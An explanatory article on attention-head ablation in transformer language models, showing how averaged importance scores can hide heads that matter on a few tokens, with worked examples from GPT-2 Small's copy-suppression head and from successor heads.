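# Attention heads that matter on few tokens, and what average importance scores miss

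## How head importance is measured and what an average can hide

An attention head is one of the parallel units in each layer of a transformer, the kind of neural network behind almost all current language models. It moves information from other positions in a text to the current one. Models have from about a hundred to several thousand heads, and researchers who want to explain a model or make it smaller need to know which heads matter. The usual test is to remove one head, run the model on a body of text and record how much worse its predictions become on average. This average is a sound measure of how much the head helps the model's predictions across the whole text, but a poor guide to the importance of a head that helps a great deal with a few words and not at all with most.

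### Predictions, losses and heads

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the next one. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole text, a decomposition from which Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, start:

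$$p(\text{text}) = \prod_{k=1}^{n} p(w_k \mid w_{<k})$$

Here *w_k* is the *k*-th of the *n* tokens, and the symbol after the bar stands for all the tokens before it.

The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A correct token with probability 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 nats, and one with probability 0.01 has a loss of 4.6. Each extra nat means the probability fell by a factor of about 2.7. Since logarithms turn products into sums, the losses on single tokens add up to the loss on the text, which makes the average loss per token a natural summary. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) measured an average of 3.047 nats on 3,000 web documents for GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers of 12 heads each that is still a standard object of study.

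Inside the model, every position carries a vector that the layers update one after another. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call it the residual stream and describe it as the sum of the original token embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. The heads of one layer run independently of each other, and each adds its own vector to the sum. At position *i* the output of a head is

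$$h(x)_i = W_O \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_V\, x_j$$

where *x_j* is the residual stream at position *j*. The matrices *W_V* and *W_O* are fixed after training and determine what the head copies and in what form it writes the copy. The attention weights *A_ij* depend on the text and determine where the head copies from. After the last layer another matrix converts the residual stream into one number per vocabulary token, the logits, and a function called softmax turns these into probabilities.

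Because the output is a sum, we can measure a head's importance by removing its term and running the rest of the model. The attention weights vary from token to token, so the same head's output may be decisive at one position and nearly irrelevant at the next thousand.

### Three ways to remove a head

Ablation means removing a component's output during a run of the model and measuring what changes. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) compares it to a knockout experiment in genetics, in which biologists disable a gene to find out what it does. The comparison obscures the fact that later layers still need some vector from the head, so the experimenter has to choose a replacement. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) formally defines the usual choices. Zero ablation replaces the head's output with zeros. Mean ablation replaces it with the head's average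 output over a dataset. Resample ablation replaces it with the same head's output on another, randomly drawn input. In each case the replacement carries no information about the current text.

Zero ablation and mean ablation can give different results. Suppose a head adds nearly the same large vector at every position. Later layers have adapted to that vector during training, so zeroing it can do serious damage even though it barely depends on the input. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) uses this case to explain why mean ablation is often preferable. Zeroing can also put later layers into states that never occurred in training. Zero ablation is still used, partly because it removes a head's output completely. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of heads that emerge when developers train models for reasoning, uses it for this purpose, after finding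 that the workable forms of mean ablation often separated groups of heads only weakly.

Li and Janson distinguish two sources of damage. "Deletion" is the loss of information that the head carried about the input. "Spoofing" is the harm that the replacement itself does, by making the model treat the text as a different text or by producing combinations that never arose in training. To separate the two, they used "optimal ablation", which replaces a component's output with the constant vector that does the least harm on average. They tested it on GPT-2 Small with prompts in which one person gives something to another and the model must complete the sentence with the recipient's name. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11.1% as much damage as zero ablation, 17.7% as much as resample ablation and 33.0% as much as mean ablation. By their account, the older methods mostly measure spoofing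 on this task.

When ablating a head raises the loss by several nats on a few tokens, the cause may be a replacement vector that happened to mislead the model there. Under resample ablation, another draw might leave the same tokens unaffected. Averaging over several draws per token, or repeating the measurement with a second kind of ablation, guards against this. The choice of ablation sometimes matters little. *Successor Heads* (2023) reports that its main results barely changed when resample ablation replaced mean ablation.

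A more basic mistake is to ablate something other than the head. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found existing code that zeroed a head-sized slice of the attention layer's output. The output matrix has mixed the contributions of all heads by that point, so the code removed part of every head's contribution instead of all of one head's. On a copying task, the effects it produced for the 144 heads of GPT-2 Small were almost uncorrelated with those of a correct ablation (r = 0.057), and the two methods shared none of their five most important heads.

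### The per-token effect and its mean

Let ℓ(*t*) be the loss of the intact model on token *t*, and ℓ₋ₕ(*t*) its loss on the same token with head *h* ablated. The per-token effect is the difference

$$d_h(t) = \ell_{-h}(t) - \ell(t)$$

A positive value means that the head helped at that token, and a negative value that the model did better without it. The removal divides the probability of the correct token by *e* to the power *d_h(t)*. The difference is net of whatever later components do to compensate. The mean importance score is the average over the *N* tokens of a dataset:

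$$\bar d_h = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N} d_h(t)$$

A head's average importance score equals the rise in the model's average loss when the head is removed. Averaging signed effects and averaging their absolute values give different rankings, because gains and losses cancel only in the signed average. McDougall and colleagues found that most heads in the last three layers of GPT-2 Small have a harmful direct effect on more than a quarter of tokens. The direct effect is the part that reaches the output without passing through later components.

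### The 2019 experiments and the practice that followed

The practice of removing one head at a time and measuring the effect with a single score for a whole test set goes back to *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (Michel, Levy and Neubig, 2019). A later review, *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026), credits them with introducing head ablation by zeroing. Michel, Levy and Neubig used two models that were standard at the time. One translated English into French and had 6 layers with 16 heads per attention mechanism. The other was BERT, a Google model with 12 layers of 12 heads, which they had fine-tuned to judge how one sentence's meaning bears on another's. They zeroed each head in turn and recorded accuracy for BERT and BLEU for the translation model. BLEU is a score from 0 to 100 for the overlap between the machine's translations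 and human reference translations over the whole test set.

Most heads seemed dispensable when Michel and colleagues removed them one at a time from a translation model that scored 36.05 BLEU intact. Of the 96 self-attention heads in its encoder, the part that processes the English sentence, only 8 changed the score by a statistically significant amount when removed, and removing 4 of those raised it. The largest fall from removing any one of the 96 was 0.53 points. Michel and colleagues then removed all but one head in a layer. This did little harm in most layers, but in the last layer of attention from the French side to the English side it lowered the score by 13.56 points.

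Some of the other 88 encoder heads may still matter for a few sentences, because the significance test compared BLEU over the full test set, with and without each head. A head that decided the translation of one sentence in two hundred would change that score very little, so the test would not distinguish it from a head that does nothing. Michel and colleagues noted that their results held for specific and rather small test sets, so they repeated the ablations on text from other domains. The effects of removing a head on the old and new sets correlated at above 0.5, and the heads with the largest effects tended to be the same. For the translation model, however, the scores varied much more from head to head on the new set, a collection of noisy text. Sampling error could explain this, as could heads that rarely matter on clean text but matter more often on noisy text.

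Measuring every head by ablation takes one evaluation per head, so Michel and colleagues also proposed a cheaper score. They multiplied the output of each head by a mask ξₕ, equal to 1 when the head is present and 0 when it is absent, and asked how sensitive the loss is to a small change in the mask:

$$I_h = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_m}{\partial \xi_h}\right|$$

Here *M* is the number of examples in the dataset and 𝓛 with the index *m* is the loss on the *m*-th example. To first order, changing the mask from 1 to 0 changes the loss by minus the derivative, so the score estimates the average size of the head's effect on an example's loss. One forward and one backward pass per example give the derivatives for all heads. Michel and colleagues found the absolute value crucial because, without it, strongly positive and strongly negative contributions from different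 examples cancelled. When they removed heads in order of increasing *I_h*, they could remove about 20% of the translation model's heads and 40% of BERT's with no noticeable drop in performance. Performance fell sharply when they removed more.

This score has two weaknesses when a head's effects are uneven. It takes the absolute value once per example, so gains and losses on different tokens within an example still cancel before the average. The derivative is also local, an objection Li and Janson raise to gradient measures in general, and it can be very small where a model is confident because of one head. In a toy case with two candidate tokens, the intact model gives the correct one a probability of 0.99, and the head adds 8 to that token's logit. The derivative predicts that removing the head would raise the loss by 0.01 × 8 = 0.08 nats. Actually removing it lowers the probability to about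 0.03 and raises the loss by 3.4 nats, more than forty times the predicted amount.

Researchers still remove heads one at a time and give each a single summary score. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) does this for Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B, judging each head by accuracy on MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice exam questions. Removing heads that direct most of their attention to the marker at the start of the text has minimal impact on that score. Huang uses a better measure, the average drop in the log-probability of the correct answer. GPT-2 Small solved 99.5% of Huang's copying problems, and with accuracy that high, removing a head can lower the model's confidence considerably without changing any answers. On an arithmetic task the model solved none, so accuracy could not fall at all. The log-probability changed in both settings. The ranking of heads by average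 effect also agreed almost perfectly between two halves of the copying data (a rank correlation of 0.974). This is good evidence that the averages were reliable on this narrow task, but it does not show how each head's effect was spread over the examples.

### Three heads with nearly equal averages

A constructed example separates the average from the spread. Three heads each help the model in a different pattern.

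| Head | Cost of removal where the head acts | Share of tokens where it acts | Mean effect | Fall in the correct token's probability where it acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 nats | 100% | 0.01 nats | 1% |
| B | 2 nats | 0.5% | 0.01 nats | about 7-fold |
| C | 4 nats | 0.2% | 0.008 nats | about 55-fold |

Heads A and B tie on mean importance and C ranks last, so someone pruning the lowest-ranked heads first would start with C. That is the right choice for total loss over 100,000 tokens, since removing C adds 800 nats and removing either A or B adds 1,000. But the 800 nats fall on only 200 tokens, and at each of them the probability of the correct token drops from 0.9 to below 0.02. Removing A has no noticeable effect on any token. Which head is more important depends on whether we care about total loss or the worst-affected tokens. Other summaries, such as the maximum or a high quantile,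 rank the three heads differently.

The estimate of the mean is also far less certain for B and C than for A. Suppose the tokens on which C acts are scattered independently through the text. A sample of 1,000 tokens then contains two of them on average and has about a 13% chance of containing none, in which case C appears to do nothing. Even with 10,000 tokens, the standard error of C's mean is about 0.0018 nats, nearly as large as the gap between B and C, so their ranking could easily be due to chance. In real text such tokens tend to cluster in particular documents, which makes the estimate even less certain.

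Measurements on real models show similar unevenness, though often in a milder form. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) reports on a cluster of heads that write information about position into the residual stream. Removing that information from their outputs raised the average loss by 0.0117 nats. Loss rose by 0.028 nats on tokens inside numbers, 0.016 on tokens that begin a word and 0.002 on punctuation, but fell by 0.006 on tokens that continue a word. The intervention removed only part of the output of several heads, so it does not measure the importance of any single head. The category figures are also averages, so the effect on a few number tokens could be much larger than 0.028 nats.

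### Tail share, heavy tails and sparsity

Such spreads can be described simply by the tail share, the fraction of a head's total effect that falls on its most affected tokens, for example the top 5%. With that cutoff, the tail share is 5% for head A, where every token has the same effect, and 100% for heads B and C. It would be about 15% if the effects were the absolute values of a normally distributed variable, and about 20% if they followed an exponential distribution, in which large values are more common. If a head's tail share is far above 20%, a few tokens matter much more than they would under either distribution.

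The measure needs a rule for handling positive and negative effects, because a head that is harmful on many tokens can have a net total close to zero. Dividing by that total gives shares that exceed 100% or make no sense. The 15% and 20% benchmarks apply to values that are all positive, so a fair comparison uses either absolute effects or only the helpful ones.

Informally, a distribution has a heavy tail when rare large values carry much more of the total than they would under a normal or exponential distribution. Mathematicians use a stricter definition, under which the probability of extreme values must fall more slowly than any exponential. No finite sample of tokens can prove that. Sparsity means that a head has an appreciable effect on only a few tokens. The two properties often occur together, but neither implies the other. Head B is sparse, but its effect is exactly 2 nats on every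 token it affects, so none of those tokens is extreme compared with the others, and its effects have an upper limit. A head can also be heavy-tailed without being sparse, if it affects every token and its effects follow a Pareto distribution, which economists use to model large incomes. With an exponent of 1.5, the top 5% of tokens carry about 37% of the total effect.

If a head is sparse and its effects are uniform, a few dozen affected tokens are enough to measure the effect of removing it on such tokens, and it remains only to find which contexts trigger it. If the tail is heavy, the largest effect in the sample keeps growing as the sample grows, so a modest dataset can't show how bad the worst case is. Either kind of head can have a high tail share over all tokens. Distinguishing them requires both the fraction of tokens on which the effect exceeds some small threshold and the tail share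 among those tokens alone, which is 5% for head B and 37% for the Pareto head.

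## A copy-suppressing head in GPT-2 Small, measured token by token

L10H7 in GPT-2 Small is one of the few attention heads whose effects researchers have tracked token by token through ordinary text. It is head 7 in layer 10, the second-to-last layer, with both numbers counted from zero. McDougall and colleagues ablated it on OpenWebText, an open reconstruction of GPT-2's training data, and recorded how the loss changed on each predicted token. Removing the head barely changes the average loss. About half of its benefit falls on 5% of the predicted tokens, and most of the ones they inspected follow one pattern.

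### How the head suppresses copying

On the prompt "All's fair in love and", GPT-2 Small's earlier layers favour "love" as the next word because it has just appeared. Attention head L10H7 attends back to that "love" and writes a vector into the residual stream that lowers the word's logit. Because probabilities must sum to one, this raises the probability of "war". Without the head, the model completes the phrase as "love and love". McDougall and colleagues call this copy suppression and split it into three steps: earlier components predict a token that is already in the context, the head attends to that token, and the head lowers its logit. In another of their examples, "Millions of Adobe users picked easy-to-guess Adobe" should continue with "passwords", and the head suppresses a third "Adobe".

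The head's weights allow it to do this for most tokens. For 84.7% of the vocabulary, when L10H7 attends only to a given token, that token's logit is among the ten that fall most. Many of the exceptions are function words such as "of", "the" and "in". The weights that determine where the head attends are consistent with the second step. When McDougall and colleagues fed in a prediction of one token, the head's strongest match was the same token in 95.7% of cases. The head also suppresses related forms of a word. After "America's private prisons", it lowers the logit for "prison" as well as "prisons".

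So the head isn't restricted to a small class of words. Its benefit is uneven because it depends on how confidently the rest of the model predicts a wrong repetition, as a small calculation shows. Let *p* be the probability that the model without the head gives to the repeated token, and suppose the head subtracts *a* from that token's logit and changes nothing else. If some other token comes next, ablating the head raises the loss by

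$$d = -\ln\left(1 - p\,(1 - e^{-a})\right)$$

With *a* = 1, this is 0.03 nats when *p* is 0.05, 0.38 nats when *p* is 0.5 and 0.84 nats when *p* is 0.9. The same change to the logit therefore has 26 times as large an effect at *p* = 0.9 as at *p* = 0.05.

If the repeated token does come next, the head increases the loss, by 0.62 nats when *p* is 0.5 and *a* is 1. At those values, it lowers the average loss only if the earlier layers are overconfident enough that the repeated token comes next less than 38% of the time. McDougall and colleagues found that L10H7 reduces the model's overconfidence and that most other heads increase it. They leave open whether the head formed in training because it reduces overconfidence.

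The sign of the head's mean importance therefore depends on the text. In the prompts where the model must name the recipient of a gift, the right answer is a name that has already appeared, and L10H7 lowers its logit. On repeated sequences of random tokens, where the right answer is also a repeat, L10H7 suppresses the correct token more strongly than any other head in GPT-2 Small. A researcher who scored heads only on such prompts would conclude that the model performs better without L10H7, even though the head helps on average on OpenWebText.

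### A small average effect

McDougall and colleagues mean-ablated different routes by which L10H7 influences the output and plotted the resulting average loss. The plot's loss scale runs from 3.030 to 3.044 nats. The whole scale covers less than half a percent of the model's loss, so the head's contribution to the average is on the order of 0.01 nats per token. Most of it came from the direct effect. (A footnote in the same paper puts the head's average direct effect above 0.05 nats, which would not fit on that scale. A slip of one decimal place would account for the difference, but the paper offers no explanation.)

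The next step was to look at where the effect fell. McDougall and colleagues took the 5% of completions on which the head had the greatest effect and found that these accounted for half of its loss-reducing effect across the dataset. They then drew a sample from this 5% and checked each completion against three conditions that correspond to the three steps:

- Before L10H7 acts, one of the model's ten most likely next tokens must be a token from the context. To read off the predictions at that depth, they applied the model's final matrix to the residual stream early, a technique known as the logit lens.
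- That token must be among the two to which the head attends most.
- It must also be among the ten tokens whose logits the head lowers most.

All three conditions held in 80% of the sampled completions. The conditions are fairly loose, and the paper gives no rate for the other 95% of completions, so the result does not show that copy suppression is more common where the head matters most. A related measurement suggests that one part of copy suppression, the suppression of attended tokens, is common elsewhere too. When L10H7 gave more than 10% of its attention to one token in a general sample of OpenWebText, that token was among the ten most suppressed in 78% of cases. The head seems to suppress what it attends to almost everywhere, and on most tokens this has little effect on the loss.

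Even in the top 5% of tokens, the typical effect may be modest. If the head's net benefit is 0.01 nats per token and half of it falls on 5% of the tokens, those tokens lose an average of 0.1 nats each when the head is removed, which lowers the correct token's probability by about a tenth. The remaining tokens lose about 0.005 nats each. The top group's average loss is 19 times as large, but still far below the losses of 2 or 4 nats in the constructed example of heads B and C. If the net benefit were 0.05 nats per token, the top group would lose an average of 0.5 nats. Some completions in the group must lie well above its average, though McDougall and colleagues report neither a maximum nor a figure for the top 1%.

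### Half of the net effect or half of the gains

Normally and exponentially distributed effects would give tail shares of 15% and 20%, but those benchmarks apply only when all effects are positive. L10H7 harms almost as many completions as it helps, so its 50% share may not be comparable. "Half of the loss-reducing effect" can mean half of the gains on the helped completions, or half of what remains after subtracting the harm. The wording in McDougall and colleagues fits both readings, which lead to different conclusions about the tail.

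The first comparison covers only the gains. If the head helps on about half of all completions, the top 5% of all completions are the top 10% of those it helps, so the benchmarks must be for the top 10%. That group would account for about 26% of the total gain if the gains followed the positive half of a normal distribution, and about 33% if they were exponential. The measured share is 50%, well above both. It is close to what a Pareto distribution with an exponent of about 1.4 would give, although one point on a curve can't identify the distribution.

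If the denominator is the net effect, the same 50% is very weak evidence about the tail. Suppose the effects follow a normal distribution centred 0.23 standard deviations above zero. The head then helps on 59% of completions and harms 41%, and the top 5% account for half of the net effect. This distribution has no heavy tail. The share is high only because gains and losses elsewhere cancel, leaving a small total to divide by. For a normal distribution with 55% helped and 45% harmed, the share is 87%.

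The top-5% result is good evidence that a small part of the text accounts for much of what the head adds to the average, but it is evidence of a heavy tail only on the first reading. Reporting the total gain and the total harm separately would remove the ambiguity, and the same ablation run gives both.

### An ablation that keeps only copy suppression

Inspecting the most affected completions doesn't show what the head does on the rest. To cover all of them, McDougall and colleagues designed copy suppression-preserving ablation (CSPA), which removes everything L10H7 does except copy suppression. They then measured how much the model's predictions changed. If copy suppression were the head's only function, the predictions would not change.

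CSPA changes the attention-weighted sum that makes up the head's output in two ways. First, it keeps the vectors of only the 5% of context tokens that the model predicts most strongly as the next token, and replaces the other vectors with their averages over the dataset. (This 5% is unrelated to the top 5% of completions.) Second, it keeps only the component of each remaining vector along the direction that represents the vector's own token in the output, and only if that component lowers the token's logit. In the "love and war" example, CSPA keeps the part of the head's output that comes from "love" and lowers the logit of "love".

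To score the result, they used the KL divergence, which measures how far the ablated model's output distribution lies from the intact model's. If the intact model gives token *i* the probability π*ᵢ* and the ablated model gives it π̃*ᵢ*, then

$$D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \tilde\pi) = \sum_i \pi_i \ln\frac{\pi_i}{\tilde\pi_i}$$

This is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, whether the change was good or bad for the prediction. McDougall and colleagues averaged it over OpenWebText, once for CSPA and once for a mean ablation of the head's direct effect, and defined

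$$\text{effect explained} = 1 - \frac{\overline{D}_{CSPA}}{\overline{D}_{MA}}$$

where MA stands for mean ablation. CSPA explained 76.9% of the head's effect. The restriction on what the head writes explained 81.1% when applied alone, and the restriction on where it copies from explained 95.2%.

The 76.9% is best judged against the scores of other heads. McDougall and colleagues applied the same method to every head in the last three layers, and L10H7 scored highest, but many others scored above 50%. A head can therefore reach that level even if copy suppression isn't its main function. In a stricter test, they recomputed the head's attention using only how strongly the model predicted each context token, which preserved just 25% of the effect. Adding related word forms and fitting a scale and an offset for every token in the vocabulary raised this to 61%. The remaining failures were also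 concentrated in a few cases. The modified model differed from the original by 0.1 nats of KL or more in only 57 of 6,000 cases. In 39 of those 57, the head had attended most to a capitalised word, which suggests to the researchers that their method was missing copy suppression of names.

### Explained effect by percentile

McDougall and colleagues tested whether their explanation holds where the head matters most, which a single percentage for the whole dataset can't show. They sorted all completions by the KL divergence that mean ablation causes and split them into 100 groups of equal size. They then plotted each group's average KL under mean ablation on the horizontal axis and under CSPA on the vertical axis. Copy suppression explains all of the head's effect in a group that falls on the horizontal axis and none of it in a group on the diagonal. In the percentile most affected by mean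 ablation, CSPA explained 88.1% of the head's effect.

The groups that matter least to the model are thus the ones where the account is weakest, and the overall figure partly conceals this. Dividing one average by another gives the completions with large effects more weight, as rewriting the formula makes clear:

$$1-\frac{\sum_t D_{CSPA}(t)}{\sum_t D_{MA}(t)} = \sum_t w_t\left(1-\frac{D_{CSPA}(t)}{D_{MA}(t)}\right), \qquad w_t=\frac{D_{MA}(t)}{\sum_s D_{MA}(s)}$$

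The 76.9% is a mean of the share explained on each completion, weighted by the size of the head's effect there. A completion on which the head shifts the output by 0.2 nats counts a hundred times as much as one on which it shifts it by 0.002. If the most affected percentile accounted for 20% of the total effect, for instance, the figure for the other 99% of completions would be about 74%, and that too would be weighted towards the larger effects among them. The share explained on a typical token could therefore be much lower without noticeably changing the 76.9%. This weighting is reasonable if the aim is to account for the head's influence, most of which is on the tokens with larger effects, but the result doesn't mean that the head's behaviour is explained on 76.9% of the text.

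Sorting by the damage from mean ablation will put some completions in the top percentile because the average vector happened to mislead the model, the kind of damage that Li and Janson call spoofing. CSPA leaves part of the head's real output in place, so it may do less of this damage, and the difference would then be wrongly attributed to copy suppression. Sorting the completions by the damage from a different ablation, such as resampling, and measuring the explained share on the same groups would show whether this matters.

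### The same test with the loss

KL divergence barely registers a head's effect on a single rare token. Suppose the correct token has a probability of 0.001, ablation halves it, and the other probabilities grow in proportion. The loss rises by 0.69 nats, but the KL divergence is only about 0.0002 nats, because the formula weights each token by its probability in the intact model. In *All's Fair in Love and Love*, their informal account of the project, McDougall, Conmy and Rushing list this as a lesson, saying they had long relied on KL without noticing that it mostly reflects tokens the model already gave a high probability. This weighting also favours CSPA, which by design keeps the head's effect on strongly predicted tokens and discards the rest.

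So McDougall and colleagues repeated the comparison with the loss on the correct token, once using the signed change in loss and once using its absolute value.

| Measure of the head's effect | Share that CSPA explains, all completions | Share explained in the most affected percentile |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 76.9% | 88.1% |
| Net change in loss | 82% | no single figure reported |
| Absolute change in loss | 45% | 73.3% |

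The gap between 82% and 45% can arise from cancellation. For example, suppose mean ablation changes the loss on two tokens by +0.30 and −0.20 nats, while CSPA changes it by +0.13 and −0.11. The net changes are 0.10 and 0.02, so CSPA appears to explain 1 − 0.02/0.10 = 80% of the effect. The absolute changes total 0.50 and 0.24, so by that measure it explains 1 − 0.24/0.50 = 52%. CSPA's errors on the two tokens have opposite signs, so they partly cancel in the net measure but not in the absolute one. The 45% is therefore the better guide to how well CSPA predicts the head's effect on any particular token, while the 82% measures how much of the head's contribution to the average loss copy suppression can account for.

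McDougall and colleagues attribute the low figure to a "heavy tail of cases" where the head is not very useful. By this they mean the many completions where the head's effect is small and copy suppression describes it badly, not a heavy tail in the statistical sense. The 73.3% in the most affected percentile supports their explanation. It also implies that the small effects add up to a large amount. If CSPA did no more damage than mean ablation on the other 99% of completions, those completions must account for at least 39% of the total absolute change in loss for the overall figure to be as low as 45%.

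L10H7 makes large changes on a small fraction of tokens, and these mostly fit copy suppression. Across the rest of the text it makes many small changes whose benefits and harms largely cancel.

### Other heads and newer models

It is unclear how unusual L10H7 is, because McDougall and colleagues don't report a top-5% share for any other head. A wide range of heads might show a comparable concentration just because some completions are much harder to predict than others. The paper also reports that ten of the twelve heads in L10H7's layer, including L10H7, have relatively large average direct effects compared with heads in earlier layers, so a mean importance score doesn't overlook it. L10H7 shows that the effects behind an average can be very unequal, but not that the average ranks the head wrongly.

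GPT-2 Small dates from 2019, and the evidence from other models is more about how copy suppression works than how its effects are distributed across tokens. In GPT-2 Medium, the next larger version, McDougall and colleagues searched for heads whose attention weights match predictions to earlier copies of the same token. Two heads stood out, and both were among the three that most reduced support for the correct name in the gift prompts. The researchers found weaker copy suppression in Pythia, a family of open research models. In larger models, they found no head as clean as L10H7, but they repeatedly found heads in Llama models whose weights tend to lower the logits of the tokens they attend to.

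Later work has found suppressing heads again, under narrower conditions. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) follows them through the training of three models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters, using sentence templates in which the model should avoid repeating a name. In each model, it selects the head whose replacement by its average output most weakens the preference for the correct name. These heads attend strongly to the second occurrence of the repeated name, with average attention of 0.93 in the smallest model, 0.34 in the middle one and 0.53 in the largest. Because the templates are built to make suppression useful, they can't show how often the same heads matter in ordinary text, or how unevenly their importance is spread across tokens. *Tracing Facts or Just Copies?*, a reproducibility study, tests models on prompts whose context contradicts a fact the models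 have learned. It finds that the heads that promote the factual answer do so through general copy suppression.

As of October 2026, no one appears to have published a replication of the per-token distribution in a newer model. A replication would need little extra compute, because any ablation run that reports an average loss has already computed the loss on every token. In GPT-2 Small, saving those values for all 144 heads would show whether it is unusual for the top 5% of tokens to account for half of a head's effect.

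## Successor heads and other heads that serve narrow classes of tokens

L10H7 can suppress almost any repeated word, and its effect varies because the rest of the model only sometimes predicts a wrong repetition. A successor head acts on a narrower class of tokens. It takes an item in an ordered series and raises the probability of the next one, so that "Monday" leads to "Tuesday" and "2" leads to "3". Its effect varies because most text, such as a novel, contains far fewer of these items than a numbered list does.

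### How a successor head counts

In *Successor Heads*, Gould and colleagues found these heads in GPT-2, Pythia and Llama-2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters. The head attends to the latest item in the series, and its matrices *W_V* and *W_O* map that item to the next one. For example, they turn the vector for "Monday" into one that raises the logit of "Tuesday", whereas a copying head would raise the logit of "Monday".

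Gould and colleagues found that "mod 10" features underlie the counting. These are directions in the model's internal vectors that represent a number's remainder after division by ten, so 3, 13 and 23 share one direction. They could change the head's output by adding and subtracting these directions, which is better evidence that the head uses the features than a correlation would be.

### What one successor head adds to ordinary text

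Gould and colleagues studied head 0 in layer 12 of the 24-layer Pythia-1.4B to find out where such a head helps outside purpose-built lists. They ran the model on 128 passages from the Pile, a large open collection of web pages, books, code and academic writing. Each passage had 512 tokens, giving about 65,000 predictions in total. They mean-ablated the head's direct effect, recorded how the loss changed on each token, and used fixed rules to assign the loss reductions to behaviours. An appendix repeats the analysis for the total effect, which includes everything later layers do with the head's output.

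| Behaviour | What the head helps to predict | Share of loss reduction, direct effect | Share of loss reduction, total effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succession | the next item in a series | 38.2% | 27% |
| Copying | a token from earlier in the text | 11.7% | 10% |
| Acronyms | the letters of an acronym for a phrase in the text | 10.8% | 8.2% |
| Greater-than | a number larger than an earlier one, such as the end of a range of years | 10.5% | 8.4% |
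| Other | | 28.7% | about 46% (the remainder) |

The percentages in both columns are shares of the total amount by which the head reduces the loss over the sampled tokens, not shares of the tokens. Heads with tiny and large average effects could have the same percentages, so the table can't show where a mean importance score would rank this head.

The share for succession falls from 38.2% to 27% when the later layers are included. Those layers may make up for part of the head's work on succession, or they may use its output for other purposes, which would increase the total from which the shares are calculated. The shares alone aren't enough to tell which. Succession is the head's largest identified behaviour, but it accounts for less than half of what the head contributes. Removing the head to study counting would also disrupt the model's handling of acronyms and ranges of years.

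How concentrated the effect is depends on how common each class of token is. If class *c* makes up a fraction *f_c* of the tokens and the head's average effect on that class is $\bar d_{h,c}$, then the head's mean importance score is

$$\bar d_h = \sum_c f_c\,\bar d_{h,c}$$

The share of the total that belongs to a class is $s_c = f_c\,\bar d_{h,c} / \bar d_h$, so the head's average effect on tokens in the class is $s_c/f_c$ times its overall average. Suppose succession accounts for 38.2% of the net effect and 1% of tokens continue a series. The head then helps about 38 times as much on those tokens as on average. If only one token in a thousand continues a series, the factor is 382, and if one in ten does, it is less than 4. The same 38.2% could therefore come from a head whose effect is extremely uneven across tokens or from one whose effect is fairly even. The mean score also depends on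 the dataset, because moving from novels to spreadsheets changes every $f_c$, even if the head's effect within each class stays the same.

### Picking heads by where they attend

It would be convenient to find such heads from their attention alone, without measuring their outputs. Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, tried this on three models with about a billion active parameters: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. The last is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters on each token. Xu gave the models 118 series of five items (days, months, ordinals and numbers) and picked the five heads in each model whose attention at the last item most favoured that item itself. Xu then mean-ablated the five together and, for comparison, removed five random heads from the same layers, in ten draws.

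| Model | Accuracy of the intact model | Change after removing the five selected heads | Change after removing five random heads (mean and standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 78.8% | −38 points | −21 ± 30 points |
| OLMo 1B | 80.5% | −81 points | −58 ± 18 points |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 76.3% | −2 points | −21 ± 32 points |

OLMo's 81-point fall to zero is little evidence about counting, because all five selected heads are in the first layer. The model does its basic processing of the input there, and removing any five heads from that layer is destructive. In Pythia, the top-ranked head gives 91% of its attention to the preceding token and only 7% to the current one, so it doesn't have the expected pattern. Xu selected the heads by attention and never checked whether their output favours the next item. The experiment therefore doesn't test successor heads as Gould and colleagues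 define them, though it does show that the attention pattern is a poor way to find them.

The same method gave a much clearer result for the greater-than task in one model. Xu used sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which the model must complete with a number above 32. Removing five heads from Pythia 1B lowered accuracy by 69 points from 99.6%, while removing five random heads from the same layers had no effect. Removing the corresponding five heads from OLMo lowered accuracy by less than one point, although the average gap between the logits of valid and invalid years fell from 5.0 to about 3. A small group of heads can thus be nearly indispensable for a narrow class of tokens in one model, while the corresponding heads in a similar model matter little.

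### The same token in different contexts

A class can be narrower than "numbers" or "days of the week", even just one word in one kind of phrase. Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, looked for heads that serve such classes by starting from the neurons that the heads feed. Neurons are simple units that sit in a separate block from the attention heads in each transformer layer, and some neurons in late layers promote a particular next token whenever they fire. For each of these neurons, Neo and colleagues collected the 20 prompts, out of 10,000 from the Pile, that activated it most strongly.

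They then asked which heads had activated the neuron. A head's contribution is the dot product of its output with the neuron's input weights, and they called a head active on a prompt if its contribution was more than two standard deviations above the mean for all heads. They kept the heads that were active on between 25% and 75% of a neuron's prompts. One such head helps predict "as" in phrases like "as early as" and "as high as", but is inactive in "such as" and "so long as". In GPT-2 Large, one head activates the neuron for "number" when the text is about rankings ("debuted at number one"), and another activates it for identification numbers ("passport number").

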